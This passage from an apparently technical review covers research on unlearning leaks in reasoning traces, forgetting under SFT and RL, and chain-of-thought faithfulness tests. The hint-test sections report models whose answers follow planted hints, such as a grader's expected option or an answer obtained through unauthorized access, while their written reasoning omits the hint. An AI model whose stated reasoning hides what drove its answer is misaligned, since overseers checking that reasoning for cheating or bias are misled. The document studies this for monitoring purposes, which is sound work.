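Their own method does not change the model's weights. A small classifier reads the trace sentence by sentence. At the first sentence that reveals a fact the model is meant to forget, the system cuts the trace and inserts a short learned sequence of vectors. The model then continues, usually by saying that it does not know. No answer revealed these facts, and the average score for removal from the traces was between 0.977 and 1. The score on other questions stayed within 0.016 of the original. On indirect questions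 about the same facts, the answers still revealed none of them and the trace score was at least 0.921.

Response time rose by 5.9% for questions about forgotten authors and by 0.8% for others. The larger drawback is that the method erases nothing. Maccoby and Wang describe it as mitigation, not deletion, and it protects a model only while the filter is attached. The developer also has to train a classifier and a set of vectors for each set of facts to forget. The tests covered only two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, and one kind of data. A leak spread over several sentences could also be harder for the classifier to catch.

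Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the classifier's training data and also graded the results, so a systematic error in its judgements could affect both. GPT-4o gave the same label as Claude to 94 of 100 sampled answers, which makes a large error of this kind less likely.

### When traces leak more than answers

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, tested whether a fact that remains in a model's traces but no longer appears in its answers is evidence of a hidden memory in the weights. They taught a 7-billion-weight model distilled from R1 facts about 60 fictional authors, each with a distinctive phrase, and trained it to restate the author's biography in its trace. They then applied an unlearning method to the answers only.

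The test prompt gave the opening of each phrase, and a program searched the trace and the answer for the full phrase. Before unlearning, every answer contained it. Afterwards, 60% of the answers and 83% of the traces did. By design, the unlearning did not act on the traces, so some gap between the two was to be expected.

Li and colleagues then kept the weights fixed and replaced the trace with a short neutral sentence. The share of answers containing the phrase fell from 60% to 37%, and to 20% with an empty trace. The answers therefore depended heavily on the preceding text, and the measured gap did not reflect the weights alone. In a repeat with a different random seed, the gap was 18 points, but replacing the trace instead brought the phrase back in 98 to 100% of answers.

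On a second model, the gap was −92 points because the unlearning had failed and the program often didn't separate the trace from the answer. All the answers still contained the phrase, but the program found it in only 8% of traces, although the model was still writing the biographies. In at least 60% of cases, the model omitted the marker that ends the trace, so the program treated the whole output as the answer and recorded an empty trace.

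Li and colleagues conclude that a gap between trace and answer neither proves nor rules out hidden memory in the weights. They are right about the gap, but the traces themselves are stronger evidence of memory. The prompt contained only the opening of the phrase, so when a trace completed it, the rest must have come from the weights. The size of the gap is still an unreliable measure of how much the weights retain beyond what the answers reveal.

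The leak rates of 19.7% and 31.2% after RMU are more reliable than a gap would be, because they come from a judge that assessed the traces directly. They could still change with the random seed or the rule that decides where a trace ends. Li and colleagues recommend repeating such tests with a replacement trace, and measuring the probability the model gives to the forgotten text as well as searching its output for exact matches.

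## What happens when training continues

Developers rarely stop training a model once it can reason. They may then teach it a conversational style or more mathematics, and anyone who downloads a released model can fine-tune it again. Unlike deliberate editing, this later training is not usually meant to change the model's existing reasoning, but it changes the same weights.

### Counting losses question by question

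Forgetting and backward transfer during a training stage can offset each other in a model's average score. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly before the stage and 65 after it may have gained 5 correct answers and lost none, or gained 25 and lost 20. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the answers question by question and reports gains (backward transfer) and losses (forgetting) separately, each as a share of all the questions. In the second case, backward transfer is 25% and forgetting is 20%.

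On multiple-choice tests, lucky guesses inflate both numbers. A model that guesses at random on two-option questions, once before training and once after, goes from right to wrong on 25% of them. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among the k options. There are then k − 1 wrong guesses for every lucky one, so the error rate reveals how many lucky guesses to expect. With a for accuracy, their estimate of the forgetting due to chance is

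F(chance) = (1 − a(before)) / (k − 1) × (1 − a(after)).

Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on four-option questions and no answer changes from wrong to right, so the raw forgetting is 10%. Lucky guesses made up about 6.7% of the first set of answers (0.2 / 3). Multiplying this by the later error rate of 30% gives 2 percentage points, which leaves 8% as real forgetting. Harmon and colleagues, whose formula this is, give "about 6%" for the same example.

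The correction is probably too small here. It assumes that the model later gets 30% of its lucky guesses wrong, which is its error rate over all questions. But if the model still has to guess among four options, it gets 75% of those questions wrong, and chance explains 5 points instead of 2. The formula also leaves out randomness in how a model writes its answer. A model that solves an open-ended problem on half of its attempts will go from right to wrong between two attempts a quarter of the time, even if training changed nothing. Harmon and colleagues recommend repeating the measurement with several random seeds.

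### Gains and losses in released models

Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 models with the versions they were trained from, on 12 benchmarks covering about 100 subject areas. They call forgetting low below 10%, moderate between 10% and 20%, and high above 20%.

Chain-of-thought training that started from a base model, such as the distillation of R1 into smaller models, brought large gains in mathematics and logic. Forgetting was generally low, but moderate for general knowledge and high for questions about culture. Some of the gains came from better instruction following, since base models often contain the knowledge to answer a question but need a carefully written prompt to produce the answer.

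The amount of data mattered when training started from a model that already followed instructions. The s1.1 and LIMO models, trained on about a thousand traces or fewer, forgot little and gained little outside mathematics. Larger training sets gave mixed results. The OpenThinker models, trained on a broad mixture, had low to moderate forgetting and moderate gains, while the OpenCodeReasoner models, trained on code, had high forgetting and few gains. A broad mixture may protect against forgetting, but these models also differ in other ways, and Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the results.

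Much of the apparent loss was a change in how the models answered. When the options were numbers, OpenCodeReasoner models gave the number instead of the required letter. Other models trained on code put their answers inside Python programs. A simple grading program can mark such answers wrong even when they are correct, so Harmon and colleagues also graded the answers with a language model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct seemed to forget across many subjects, mainly because it followed the prompt poorly and sometimes wrote random text in several languages.

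The change is still a problem for a user who needs a letter, but a developer might fix it with a few examples of the right format. A model that has lost a method would have to learn it again, and a forgetting score alone doesn't show which repair is needed.

Harmon and colleagues also tried merging, which averages the weights from before and after training:

θ(merged) = αθ(before) + (1 − α)θ(after).

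Merging is meant to keep the old knowledge as well as the new, but averaging two networks' weights does not average what they compute. If a network multiplies its input by two weights in turn, the pairs (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both leave the input unchanged, but their average, (1.25, 1.25), increases it by 56%. In the experiments, mixing in even a little of the earlier model made Qwen2.5-Coder-7B worse and OpenThinker3-7B severely worse. OpenThinker-7B improved slightly overall but still showed moderate forgetting. Merging might work better with more than two sets of weights, since earlier studies often combined eight or more.

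### Correct answers that come and go

Models also gain and lose correct answers within a single training run. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 mathematics problems, using RL in some runs and SFT in others. They tested eight checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in the run. After RL, the final checkpoint of the 7-billion-weight model solved 73.8% of MATH-500, but 89.6% of the problems had a correct answer from at least one checkpoint. So 15.8% of the problems were solved earlier in training but not at the end.

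This share ranged from 6.4% to 56.1% across models and benchmarks. The abstract calls it a share of the final errors, but by Li and colleagues' definition it is a share of all questions. In the MATH-500 example, the 15.8% of problems make up about 60% of the final errors.

The highest figures come from GPQA, where each question has four options, and they are weak evidence of forgetting. A model that guessed independently at eight checkpoints would get about 90% of the questions right at least once (1 − 0.75⁸). The model with the 56.1% figure got 81.4% right at least once. Guessing rarely works on the two mathematics benchmarks, where the figures were between 6.4% and 29.8%. Li and colleagues had the models always choose the most likely token, which removes the randomness of sampling. Even then, when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change in the weights can change which one the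 model chooses and alter the rest of the trace. Many of the apparently forgotten problems may therefore have been at the edge of the model's ability throughout.

The earlier checkpoints can still be useful. Li and colleagues spread 64 attempts at each problem over the eight checkpoints instead of taking them all from the final one. The share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose by 19 percentage points on AIME 2024, 13 on AMC (another mathematics competition) and 4 on AIME 2025. To see why, suppose the final checkpoint never solves a problem, but one earlier checkpoint solves it 10% of the time. All 64 attempts from the final checkpoint would fail, while eight attempts from the earlier one would include a correct answer 57% of the time.

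A user without an answer key also has to know which attempt to trust. Taking the most common answer among the 64 attempts as the model's answer gave gains of more than 8, 7 and 7 points. This method recovers lost answers without retraining, but the developer has to store and run several versions of the model. Li and colleagues reduce the storage by training LoRAs, so the checkpoints share one set of frozen weights.

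### Repeated solutions and later training

A reasoning skill can look secure at the end of one training stage and still break in the next. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, tested whether this depends on how often a model sees the same worked solutions. This matters in practice because developers who train on small sets often repeat them, as in the s1 recipe, which makes 5 passes over its set, and LIMO, which makes 15.

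Sheikh trained LoRAs of rank 32 on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, using correct solutions that the model had written itself. The model could already solve 94.7% of the test problems, so the training had little to teach it. Any later difference between the trained models would have to come from how they had seen the solutions. Each model received 140 updates of 32 examples:

- The drilled model saw 579 solutions, one per problem, about eight times each.
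- The once-trained model saw 4,480 different solutions once each.
- The fresh-solution model saw the same problems as the drilled model, equally often, but usually with a different solution each time.

Sheikh then trained all three on non-mathematical data. The most realistic later stage was a single pass through 8,544 everyday instructions with human-written responses, at the same learning rate as before. Two harsher tests used only 20 updates but tripled the learning rate, one with the same instructions and the other with short puzzles whose training answers contained no reasoning. The table gives the share of test problems solved when the model had to begin with a reasoning trace.

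| Training on solutions | Before the later stage | One pass of instructions | Instructions, triple rate | Bare answers, triple rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 94.7% | 94.5% | 95.6% | 91.7% |
| Once-trained | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Drilled | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| Fresh-solution | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |

The fresh-solution model was trained on as few problems as the drilled model but kept its accuracy, so the damage came from repeated training on the same texts. A copy of the drilled model saved after about three passes also stayed accurate in both harsher tests. When Sheikh used traces from a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, the drilled model's accuracy fell to 33.7% and 1.1% in those tests, while the once-trained model stayed above 94%.

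Sheikh repeated the experiment with new problems and random seeds. The drilled model lost more than the others every time, but the size of the loss varied widely. In the harsher instruction test, the drilled models lost between 12.6 and 61.1 points more than the once-trained ones.

The later stage seems to have suppressed the drilled model's reasoning without erasing it. After the harsher instruction test, one update on 32 new mathematics solutions raised its accuracy from 59.3% to 84.7%, and five updates closed 98% of the gap to the once-trained model. Twenty updates on chat responses with a reasoning trace but almost no mathematics worked equally well, so the model must have kept most of its mathematical knowledge. Adding "Wait" to make the model continue whenever it stopped early recovered only 41% of the extra loss.

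Part of the loss arose because the models no longer began reasoning traces on their own. After the harsher instruction test, none of the 9-billion-weight models that Sheikh checked, including the base model, still did so, and each solved about a third of the problems or fewer. When they answered freely, the drilled and once-trained models were only 9.7 points apart, compared with 35.4 points when Sheikh forced them to start with a trace. A tester who used only free answers would have thought that both models had lost the ability to reason.

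Replay, which mixes some of the old training data into the new, prevented most of the damage in a milder test. Sheikh trained on instructions for 60 updates at the ordinary learning rate, and two of the 32 examples in each update were old solutions. The drilled model's extra loss fell from 13.1 points to 1.1. Replay takes little extra work for a developer who still has the old data, but someone who downloads only the weights may not have it. Sheikh did not test replay in the harsher stages.

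How repetition causes the damage is still unclear. It made the drilled model more confident in its most likely tokens, and the base model's own solutions became about 10% less probable per token. To test whether this sharpening was the cause, Sheikh trained another model, with almost no repetition, on solutions sampled to favour likely tokens. That model moved three-quarters as far from the base model by the same measure, but showed almost no damage on either of the harsher tests. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the damage might start at a threshold between the two levels of sharpening.

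The results also cover a narrow range of conditions. Sheikh used only LoRAs, and each later stage continued training the same adapter, so full fine-tuning may behave differently. The base model was also already familiar with the mathematics. Repetition mainly reduced learning on a method the model could not yet carry out within the token limit, multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7. The drilled model reached 37.9% and the once-trained model 66.3%, and the harsher instruction test wiped out the skill in both. Harmon and colleagues found little forgetting after s1.1 and LIMO training, but that finding concerns what the models knew before and doesn't show that their new reasoning would survive another stage.

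### Why RL may forget less than SFT

In several controlled experiments, RL damaged a model's earlier abilities less than SFT did. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on six unrelated benchmarks. RL improved performance on the new tasks with almost no loss on the benchmarks, while SFT reached similar scores only with substantial forgetting.

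They found that forgetting tracked how far a model's outputs on the new task had moved from the original model's outputs. The measure is the average of

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y | x) log [π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)],

where π₀ is the model before training, π is the model after it, and the sum runs over possible outputs y to a prompt x from the new task. A developer can estimate this without knowing which old abilities to test.

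RL tends to keep this distance small because it learns from the model's own attempts. Suppose a model is asked for 7 × 26. It splits the number in 60% of its attempts, rounds and corrects in 10%, and makes a mistake in 30%. Filtering out the mistakes gives 86% splitting and 14% rounding, which preserves the original six-to-one preference. SFT on traces that always use rounding pushes the model towards 100% rounding. Both models would answer every question correctly, but the first is much closer to the original, with a KL(π ‖ π₀) of 0.36 compared with 2.30 for the second.

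Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the solution closest to the original model, as measured by KL(π ‖ π₀), where π is the trained model and π₀ is the original. In their experiments, however, the best predictor of forgetting was the divergence in the other direction, KL(π₀ ‖ π), although both predicted forgetting well in a small test network.

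That network had to label images of digits, and any even label counted as correct for an even digit. It had also learned to classify clothing, and the researchers measured forgetting by how well it could still do so. A curve based on KL(π₀ ‖ π) explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues then calculated which correct labels would change the network least. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL, which is good evidence that the choice of training targets mattered more than the algorithm. In the language models, the same kind of curve explained 71% of the variation.

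The size of the weight change was a poorer guide, explaining 34 to 58% of the variation in the small network. Cai and colleagues found that SFT updates are one to two orders of magnitude larger than RL updates, which raises the concern that SFT after RL could overwrite what RL taught. That is possible, but update size alone doesn't determine whether it happens. In an arithmetic task, Sheikh applied the harsher test with bare answers, which is a form of SFT, to a model trained with RL, and it lost at most 4.2 points. Two models trained on that model's solutions lost about 70.

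### Training on what the model writes now

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a similar difference between RL and SFT with other models and tasks. SFT trained the models to imitate a 70-billion-weight Llama model. The table shows the gain on the target task and the average loss on the others, in percentage points. A negative loss is a small improvement. Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle.

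| Model and target task | SFT: gain / loss elsewhere | RL: gain / loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
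| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy data, meaning text written by the current version of the model. Removing RL's KL penalty made little difference in most of their experiments. A simpler RL algorithm without the comparison between attempts learned less but also forgot little. Shenfeld and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after finding that negative examples were unnecessary as long as the model learned from its own current output.

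SFT can use such data too. Chen and colleagues had the model write new solutions at the start of each pass, which takes less compute than generating new text at every step, as RL does. They then trained it on the correct ones. The model matched or exceeded ordinary SFT on the target task, with little or no forgetting. Forgetting was still severe when they used only solutions the model had written before training began.

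The simplest version of the KL argument does not easily explain that last result. The original model was already likely to produce its own correct solutions, so training on them should shift it very little. In Sheikh's experiments, one pass over such solutions hardly shifted the model, but repeated passes shifted it a lot because it fitted the particular texts. Chen and colleagues trained for two passes, so repetition may have contributed. The learning rate may also have contributed, since a lower rate reduced forgetting in their SFT runs, although it also prevented the model from reaching the same score on the target task.

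Chen and colleagues also report that the link between KL and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments. They offer a different explanation for why RL can cause less forgetting than SFT, using a simulation in which one hump of a probability curve stands for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the model's curve had only one hump, SFT preserved slightly more of the old knowledge than RL. When it had two, RL could move the new hump while leaving the old one largely intact, whereas SFT also drew probability away from the old hump. The simulation shows one way RL could cause less forgetting, but a language model's knowledge is far more complicated than this curve.

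If a problem is so hard that all the model's attempts fail, on-policy RL has no correct attempt to reinforce. *Finetuning with Sampling* (Karan, Chen and Du, 2026) therefore starts from an expert's trace and rewrites it step by step into something the model would be more likely to write. Each rewrite must stay equivalent to the original, which in mathematics means using the expert's information and reaching the correct answer. If the rewriting procedure is as likely to turn one version into another as to do the reverse, the algorithm always accepts a new version that is more probable under the model, and accepts one that is half as probable 50% of the time.

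Karan and colleagues then use ordinary SFT on the rewritten traces. In a chemistry experiment, the model did better on the new task and kept more of its old abilities than with SFT on the original traces or with self-distillation, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the expert's material. The method could help when a model needs to learn something it cannot yet find by itself, though rewriting every trace takes extra computation.

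### What a circuit comparison adds

Changes in a model's outputs might not reflect changes in the computation behind them. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) studied the attention heads, which move information between tokens, in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They trained the model to answer science questions, first with SFT and then with RL. In each version, they looked for the heads that mattered when they swapped details of a chemistry question, such as the molecule.

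The original model's circuit contained 297 heads. The SFT model's circuit included about 52% of them, and the RL model's about 68%. The RL model also kept more of its earlier abilities, although its outputs had a higher KL divergence from the original model's. Rojas Nunez and colleagues conclude that output KL alone does not fully predict forgetting.

This challenges Shenfeld and colleagues less than it seems to, because they measured KL on the new task, while Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured it on the old ones. The circuits also belong to the new task, chemistry, so they don't directly show what happened to the computations behind the old abilities.

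The overlap figures also need a baseline, because each circuit contains around half of the model's heads and even unrelated circuits would overlap a lot. A random selection of heads as large as the SFT circuit would include about 46% of the original circuit's heads, not far below the observed 52%. For the RL circuit, the difference is clearer, with 51% expected by chance and 68% observed. Because the RL stage started from the SFT model, RL may have brought back some heads that SFT had displaced, rather than preserving them throughout.

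### Which strategies survive

KL measures how far a model has moved, but not which methods it has stopped using. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, study this with a mathematical model that first chooses a strategy z and then carries it out. After training, the probability of a strategy on a new problem x′ is proportional to

π₀(z | x′) × Πᵢ [π(z | xᵢ) / π₀(z | xᵢ)]^cᵢ,

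where xᵢ are the training problems and cᵢ measures how closely each one resembles the new problem. If training makes a strategy more common on similar problems, it becomes more common on the new one too.

Suppose RL trains a model on one problem that only splitting can solve, and splitting rises from 60% to 90% of its attempts while rounding falls from 40% to 10%. On a new problem with a similarity of 0.5, where the model used each strategy half the time, splitting rises to about 71% and rounding falls to 29%. This helps if splitting solves the new problem, but if only rounding does, the model has become worse at it, even though it can still round.

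If training continues long enough, the theory predicts that RL keeps the strategies with the most support from similar training problems, along with the model's old preferences among them. SFT keeps only the strategies that were most common in the demonstrations for similar problems. For example, if splitting and rounding both solve the training problems but the demonstrations always use rounding, RL keeps both and SFT keeps only rounding. RL should therefore preserve more strategies than SFT, though it can still suppress one that another task needs.

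Cheng and colleagues found examples of both outcomes when they trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on mathematics. SFT caused broad forgetting, especially in Gemma. RL always improved mathematics, but it moved the two models' scores in opposite directions on many other tasks, although they had trained on the same problems. GPQA-Diamond was an exception to the general pattern, with Qwen scoring higher after SFT than after RL. The theorem allows for this result, since demonstrations can happen to favour strategies that suit another task, but the result shows that RL does not always transfer better.

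Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies in Qwen's traces. Over 16 attempts per question, the average number of distinct strategies fell from 3.24 before RL to 2.66 after. Yet 12.7% of the RL model's traces used a strategy that the base model had not used in its 16 attempts at that question. These strategies may not be new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has about a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

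The theory does not prove what happens in a real language model, because it assumes a fixed list of strategies and unchanging internal features. Its most precise predictions are for training that continues to its limit. A real run stops much earlier, so a strategy the theory predicts will disappear may only become less common.

### Why the released models show no clear difference

Harmon and colleagues grouped SFT and RL together because the two had similar effects on forgetting in their comparisons. This is consistent with the controlled experiments, which trained the same model on the same task in different ways. The released models differed in their starting points, data and amount of training, any of which could hide an effect of the method. Cheng and colleagues found that the same RL data helped one model and harmed another on the same task, which shows how strong the effects of such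 differences can be.

Some released models had also changed very little. Intellect-2, trained with RL, showed minimal forgetting but also made negligible gains on the mathematics tests it had trained for. Its low forgetting may be due more to the small size of the change than to RL. Developers also choose their data and settings partly to protect general abilities, so a released SFT model may have avoided much of the damage that SFT can cause.

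The controlled studies used models with at most 14 billion weights and a few narrow tasks, and their SFT and RL runs often differed in learning rate as well as method. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, for example, the SFT rate was 50 times the RL rate. Shenfeld and colleagues dealt with this problem best, by comparing many settings of each method. The studies give good evidence that RL causes less forgetting than SFT when the model and task are the same. However, a developer choosing between two released models cannot infer from the training method alone which one has forgotten less.

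## Tests that alter the prompt or the written reasoning

A tester can learn something about a reasoning trace without examining the weights, by changing the prompt or the trace and recording what happens to the answer.

### Adding a hint to the prompt

A hint test checks whether a model's reasoning trace mentions one known influence on its answer. The tester asks the same question with and without a hint. Suppose a model normally answers 182 when asked for 7 × 26, but answers 192 when the prompt adds that a professor believes the answer is 192. The hint has probably changed the answer, so the tester checks whether the second trace mentions the professor.

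*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested cues such as an answer attributed to an authority figure. The cues changed the models' answers but did not appear in their written reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., 2025) tested six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

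Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, adapted the six hints for 12 open-weight models with 7 to 685 billion weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then once with each hint, which always pointed to a wrong option. A case counted only if the model's answer changed to the hinted option. The five hints that added text to the prompt produced 10,276 such cases.

Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each trace relied on the hint. As a second method, Young searched the traces for keywords and sent the ones that had no match to a panel of three other language models.

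| Hint | Cases | Acknowledged (Claude) | Acknowledged (keywords and panel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the prompt contain this as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
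| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Claude classified the traces as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of all cases, with rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rates were lowest for hints that appealed to an expert or to the model's own earlier answer. Young suggests that training may encourage models to discuss rule-breaking openly, but did not test this.

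The two methods disagree most about the professor hint. A trace that quotes the professor and then argues for the same answer on other grounds would pass the keyword search, but the Claude judge might decide that the trace did not depend on the hint. The choice of method also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B is seventh according to Claude and first according to the other method, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think falls from third to ninth, although Young describes the ranking as stable.

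DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 74.8%, almost twice the 39% in the earlier study. Young points out that the new hints were more explicit and the judging criteria broader, and that the provider may have updated the model. A disclosure rate is therefore hard to interpret without the hint's wording and the scoring rule.

Some answers may also have changed for unrelated reasons. The sixth hint only reordered the options so that the target came first, and 186 answers changed to the target. If unrelated changes were equally common with the hint about an earlier conversation, they would make up 29% of its 650 cases, and in those cases there would have been no influence for the trace to mention. The true share could be smaller, because the new order may itself have influenced some answers. Repeating each question without a hint would give a better estimate.

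A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but in only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this gap as suppression. At least some of it may have a simpler explanation, since the prompt asked for one option and a short answer had little reason to discuss the hint. Either way, a reader who sees only the final answer misses most of the acknowledgements.

### What a missing mention shows

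A trace that omits a hint leaves out one influence on the answer, but the rest of it may still be accurate. A model could use the professor's number to choose between two calculations and then write out the one it chose. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* found that hints often affected the answer by influencing the trace, even when the trace did not mention them.

Hints may also make the written reasoning matter less to the answer than it usually does. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step of a trace changed the model's chance of reaching its final answer. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 questions about whether a person had behaved wrongly. Without a hint, 58% of the responses contained at least one step that clearly changed this chance. With a hint, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time. At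 least for this small model, hint-test traces differ from ordinary ones, so a low disclosure rate does not show that ordinary traces are equally misleading.

Hint tests are still good evidence that an influence can be present even when the written reasoning doesn't mention it. This matters for monitoring because a person checking the reasoning for cheating or bias usually doesn't know which influence to look for.

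### Changing the written steps

A researcher can change a written step, as with the false 52 in the earlier example, and let the model finish. If the 42 in the trace for 7 × 26 is changed to 45, an answer of 185 suggests that the model used the trace, while 182 suggests that it bypassed the trace or corrected the error without writing the correction down. Asking for the answer without any trace can help separate these two explanations. If the model usually gets the answer wrong without a trace, a bypass is less likely.

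Truncation cuts the trace short to test whether the model needs to write the remaining steps. The researcher might stop the trace after 140 and ask for the answer immediately. If the model still answers 182, it did not need to write the remaining steps, although it may have needed the earlier ones.

Paraphrasing tests whether the exact wording matters. A researcher might replace "7 × 6 = 42" with "six sevens make forty-two". If the answer stays the same, it probably doesn't depend on information hidden in the original wording. If it changes, the new wording may simply have confused the model.

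In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues tested Claude models with all three kinds of change. They found that the models relied on their traces much more for some tasks than for others, so a result on one task doesn't measure a model's faithfulness in general.

These tests are limited because edited traces are unusual inputs. A model that nearly always multiplies 7 by 6 correctly has rarely had to continue from a trace that gives the product as 45. The error may prompt it to recheck a step it would normally use without checking, or it may confuse the model and worsen the answer in a way unrelated to the reasoning. A small, plausible change to a number is easier to interpret than a page of scrambled text, but it can still be unfamiliar to the model.

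### Measured importance and judged importance

Du and colleagues avoid unnatural edits by using only text that the model wrote. They stop a trace at every step and let the model continue 50 times from each stopping point. The value V of a stopping point is the share of continuations that reach the answer in the original trace. A step's importance is its advantage, the difference in value that it makes:

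A(step) = V(after the step) − V(before the step).

In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. One of these steps did not change its chance of reaching the final answer. The other led it to find a wrong sign in a point's coordinates, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%. The two steps were worded similarly, so it was hard to tell from the text alone which one mattered.

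For Qwen3-1.7B with its long-reasoning mode off, only 1.8% of steps in the main test set changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points with sufficient statistical confidence. Du and colleagues asked other language models to find these important steps by reading the traces. Even a perfect judge could not have achieved a perfect score, because the measured importance was a noisy estimate. Du and colleagues therefore calculated the highest score possible given this noise, and the strongest untrained judge achieved about a ninth of it.

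Training the judges on measured importance helped, mainly on responses with wrong answers. Of the 0.5% of steps they rated most important, 55 to 60% had measured importance when the answer was wrong, compared with 8 to 16% when it was correct. Some of the success on wrong answers may come from an easy pattern, since the important step was often the one where the model stated its answer. All the judges were language models, so the results do not show how well people would do.

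A step can have zero advantage and still be necessary to the calculation, because advantage measures whether the step made the outcome more likely than it already was. If the model would work out that 7 × 6 = 42 in every continuation anyway, writing it has zero advantage, but changing the written 42 to 45 could still change the answer. Such an edit tests whether the model uses what the step contains.

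This distinction also affects the study's broader claim that Qwen3-1.7B had effectively solved more problems before its response began when it used its long-reasoning mode. Du and colleagues base this on the share of responses with a better-than-even chance of a correct answer throughout, which rose from 24% to 61% in that mode. Every continuation includes the rest of the reasoning, so a high chance at the start shows that the model reliably solves the problem when it can write a trace. Researchers would need to examine its activations to find out whether it already had the answer.

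### Measures of information flow

Hint tests and edits need a suitable hint or mistake for each task. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) propose measures that work on any trace, based on three properties of a faithful trace. As before, x is the prompt, z the trace and y the answer.

Sufficiency means that the trace contains enough information to determine the answer. Jia and colleagues give the trace to a separate model q and measure its uncertainty about the answer as entropy:

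H(y | z) = −Σ q(y | z) log₂ q(y | z).

If the trace ends with 140 + 42, the separate model might give 182 a probability of 97% and three other numbers 1% each, an entropy of about 0.24 bits. If the trace contains only "multiply carefully" and leaves four answers equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. A trace that just states 182 would also produce low entropy, so low entropy does not show that the original model reasoned its way to the answer.

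*CASE* uses completeness to define faithfulness. Completeness is the condition p(y | x, z) = p(y | z), meaning that once the reasoning trace z is known, the prompt x does not help predict the answer y. A trace that omits an influential hint fails this condition, because the prompt still helps predict the answer.

A trace is necessary if changing it changes the answer. In the multiplication example, an answer of 185 after the change to 45 is evidence of necessity. A necessary trace could still omit a hint, so necessity does not guarantee completeness.

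To estimate completeness and necessity, Jia and colleagues measure how sensitive the answer is to each token. For each token t, gₜ is the size of the gradient of the loss on the answer with respect to the token's internal representation. The trace's share of the total is

Σ(trace) gₜ / Σ(all tokens) gₜ.

If the values add up to 2 for the prompt, 6 for the trace and 2 for the answer, the trace's share is 60% and the prompt's is 20%. A high share for the trace suggests necessity, and a low share for the prompt suggests completeness. But a long trace can get a larger share just because it contains more tokens. A gradient also measures the effect of a tiny change, which may differ from the effect of replacing 42 with 45.

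Researchers can also prevent the answer tokens from attending to the prompt or the reasoning trace and measure how much the answer probabilities change. Blocking attention to the prompt doesn't fully remove its influence, because the activations at the trace's positions still carry information from it.

Jia and colleagues checked their measures on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four language models judged that Qwen3-8B had acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases and a 14-billion-weight model distilled from R1 in 54.3%. Qwen3-8B also scored as more faithful than the distilled model on the entropy and gradient measures, but less faithful on the measure that blocked access to the trace. This check is limited because a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have an even chance of ranking two models correctly.

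### Training the answer to depend on the trace

Jia and colleagues also changed RL to discourage shortcuts from the prompt to the answer by restricting what the model could learn from its attempts. The model still wrote these attempts and received rewards as usual. Their most consistent method, CoT Gradient, lets only the computation at the trace's positions contribute directly to the weight update. The model still computes at the answer's positions, but training doesn't directly reinforce a shortcut there. Two other methods block the path from the answer to the prompt during the update, and a fourth disturbs the model's representation of the prompt.

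They first trained a small model, Gemma3-1B, on arithmetic problems that included a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary RL, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses, but its traces rarely contained the guessed number. All four methods made the number appear more often. CoT Gradient also gave clearly better accuracy on problems with a wrong guess.

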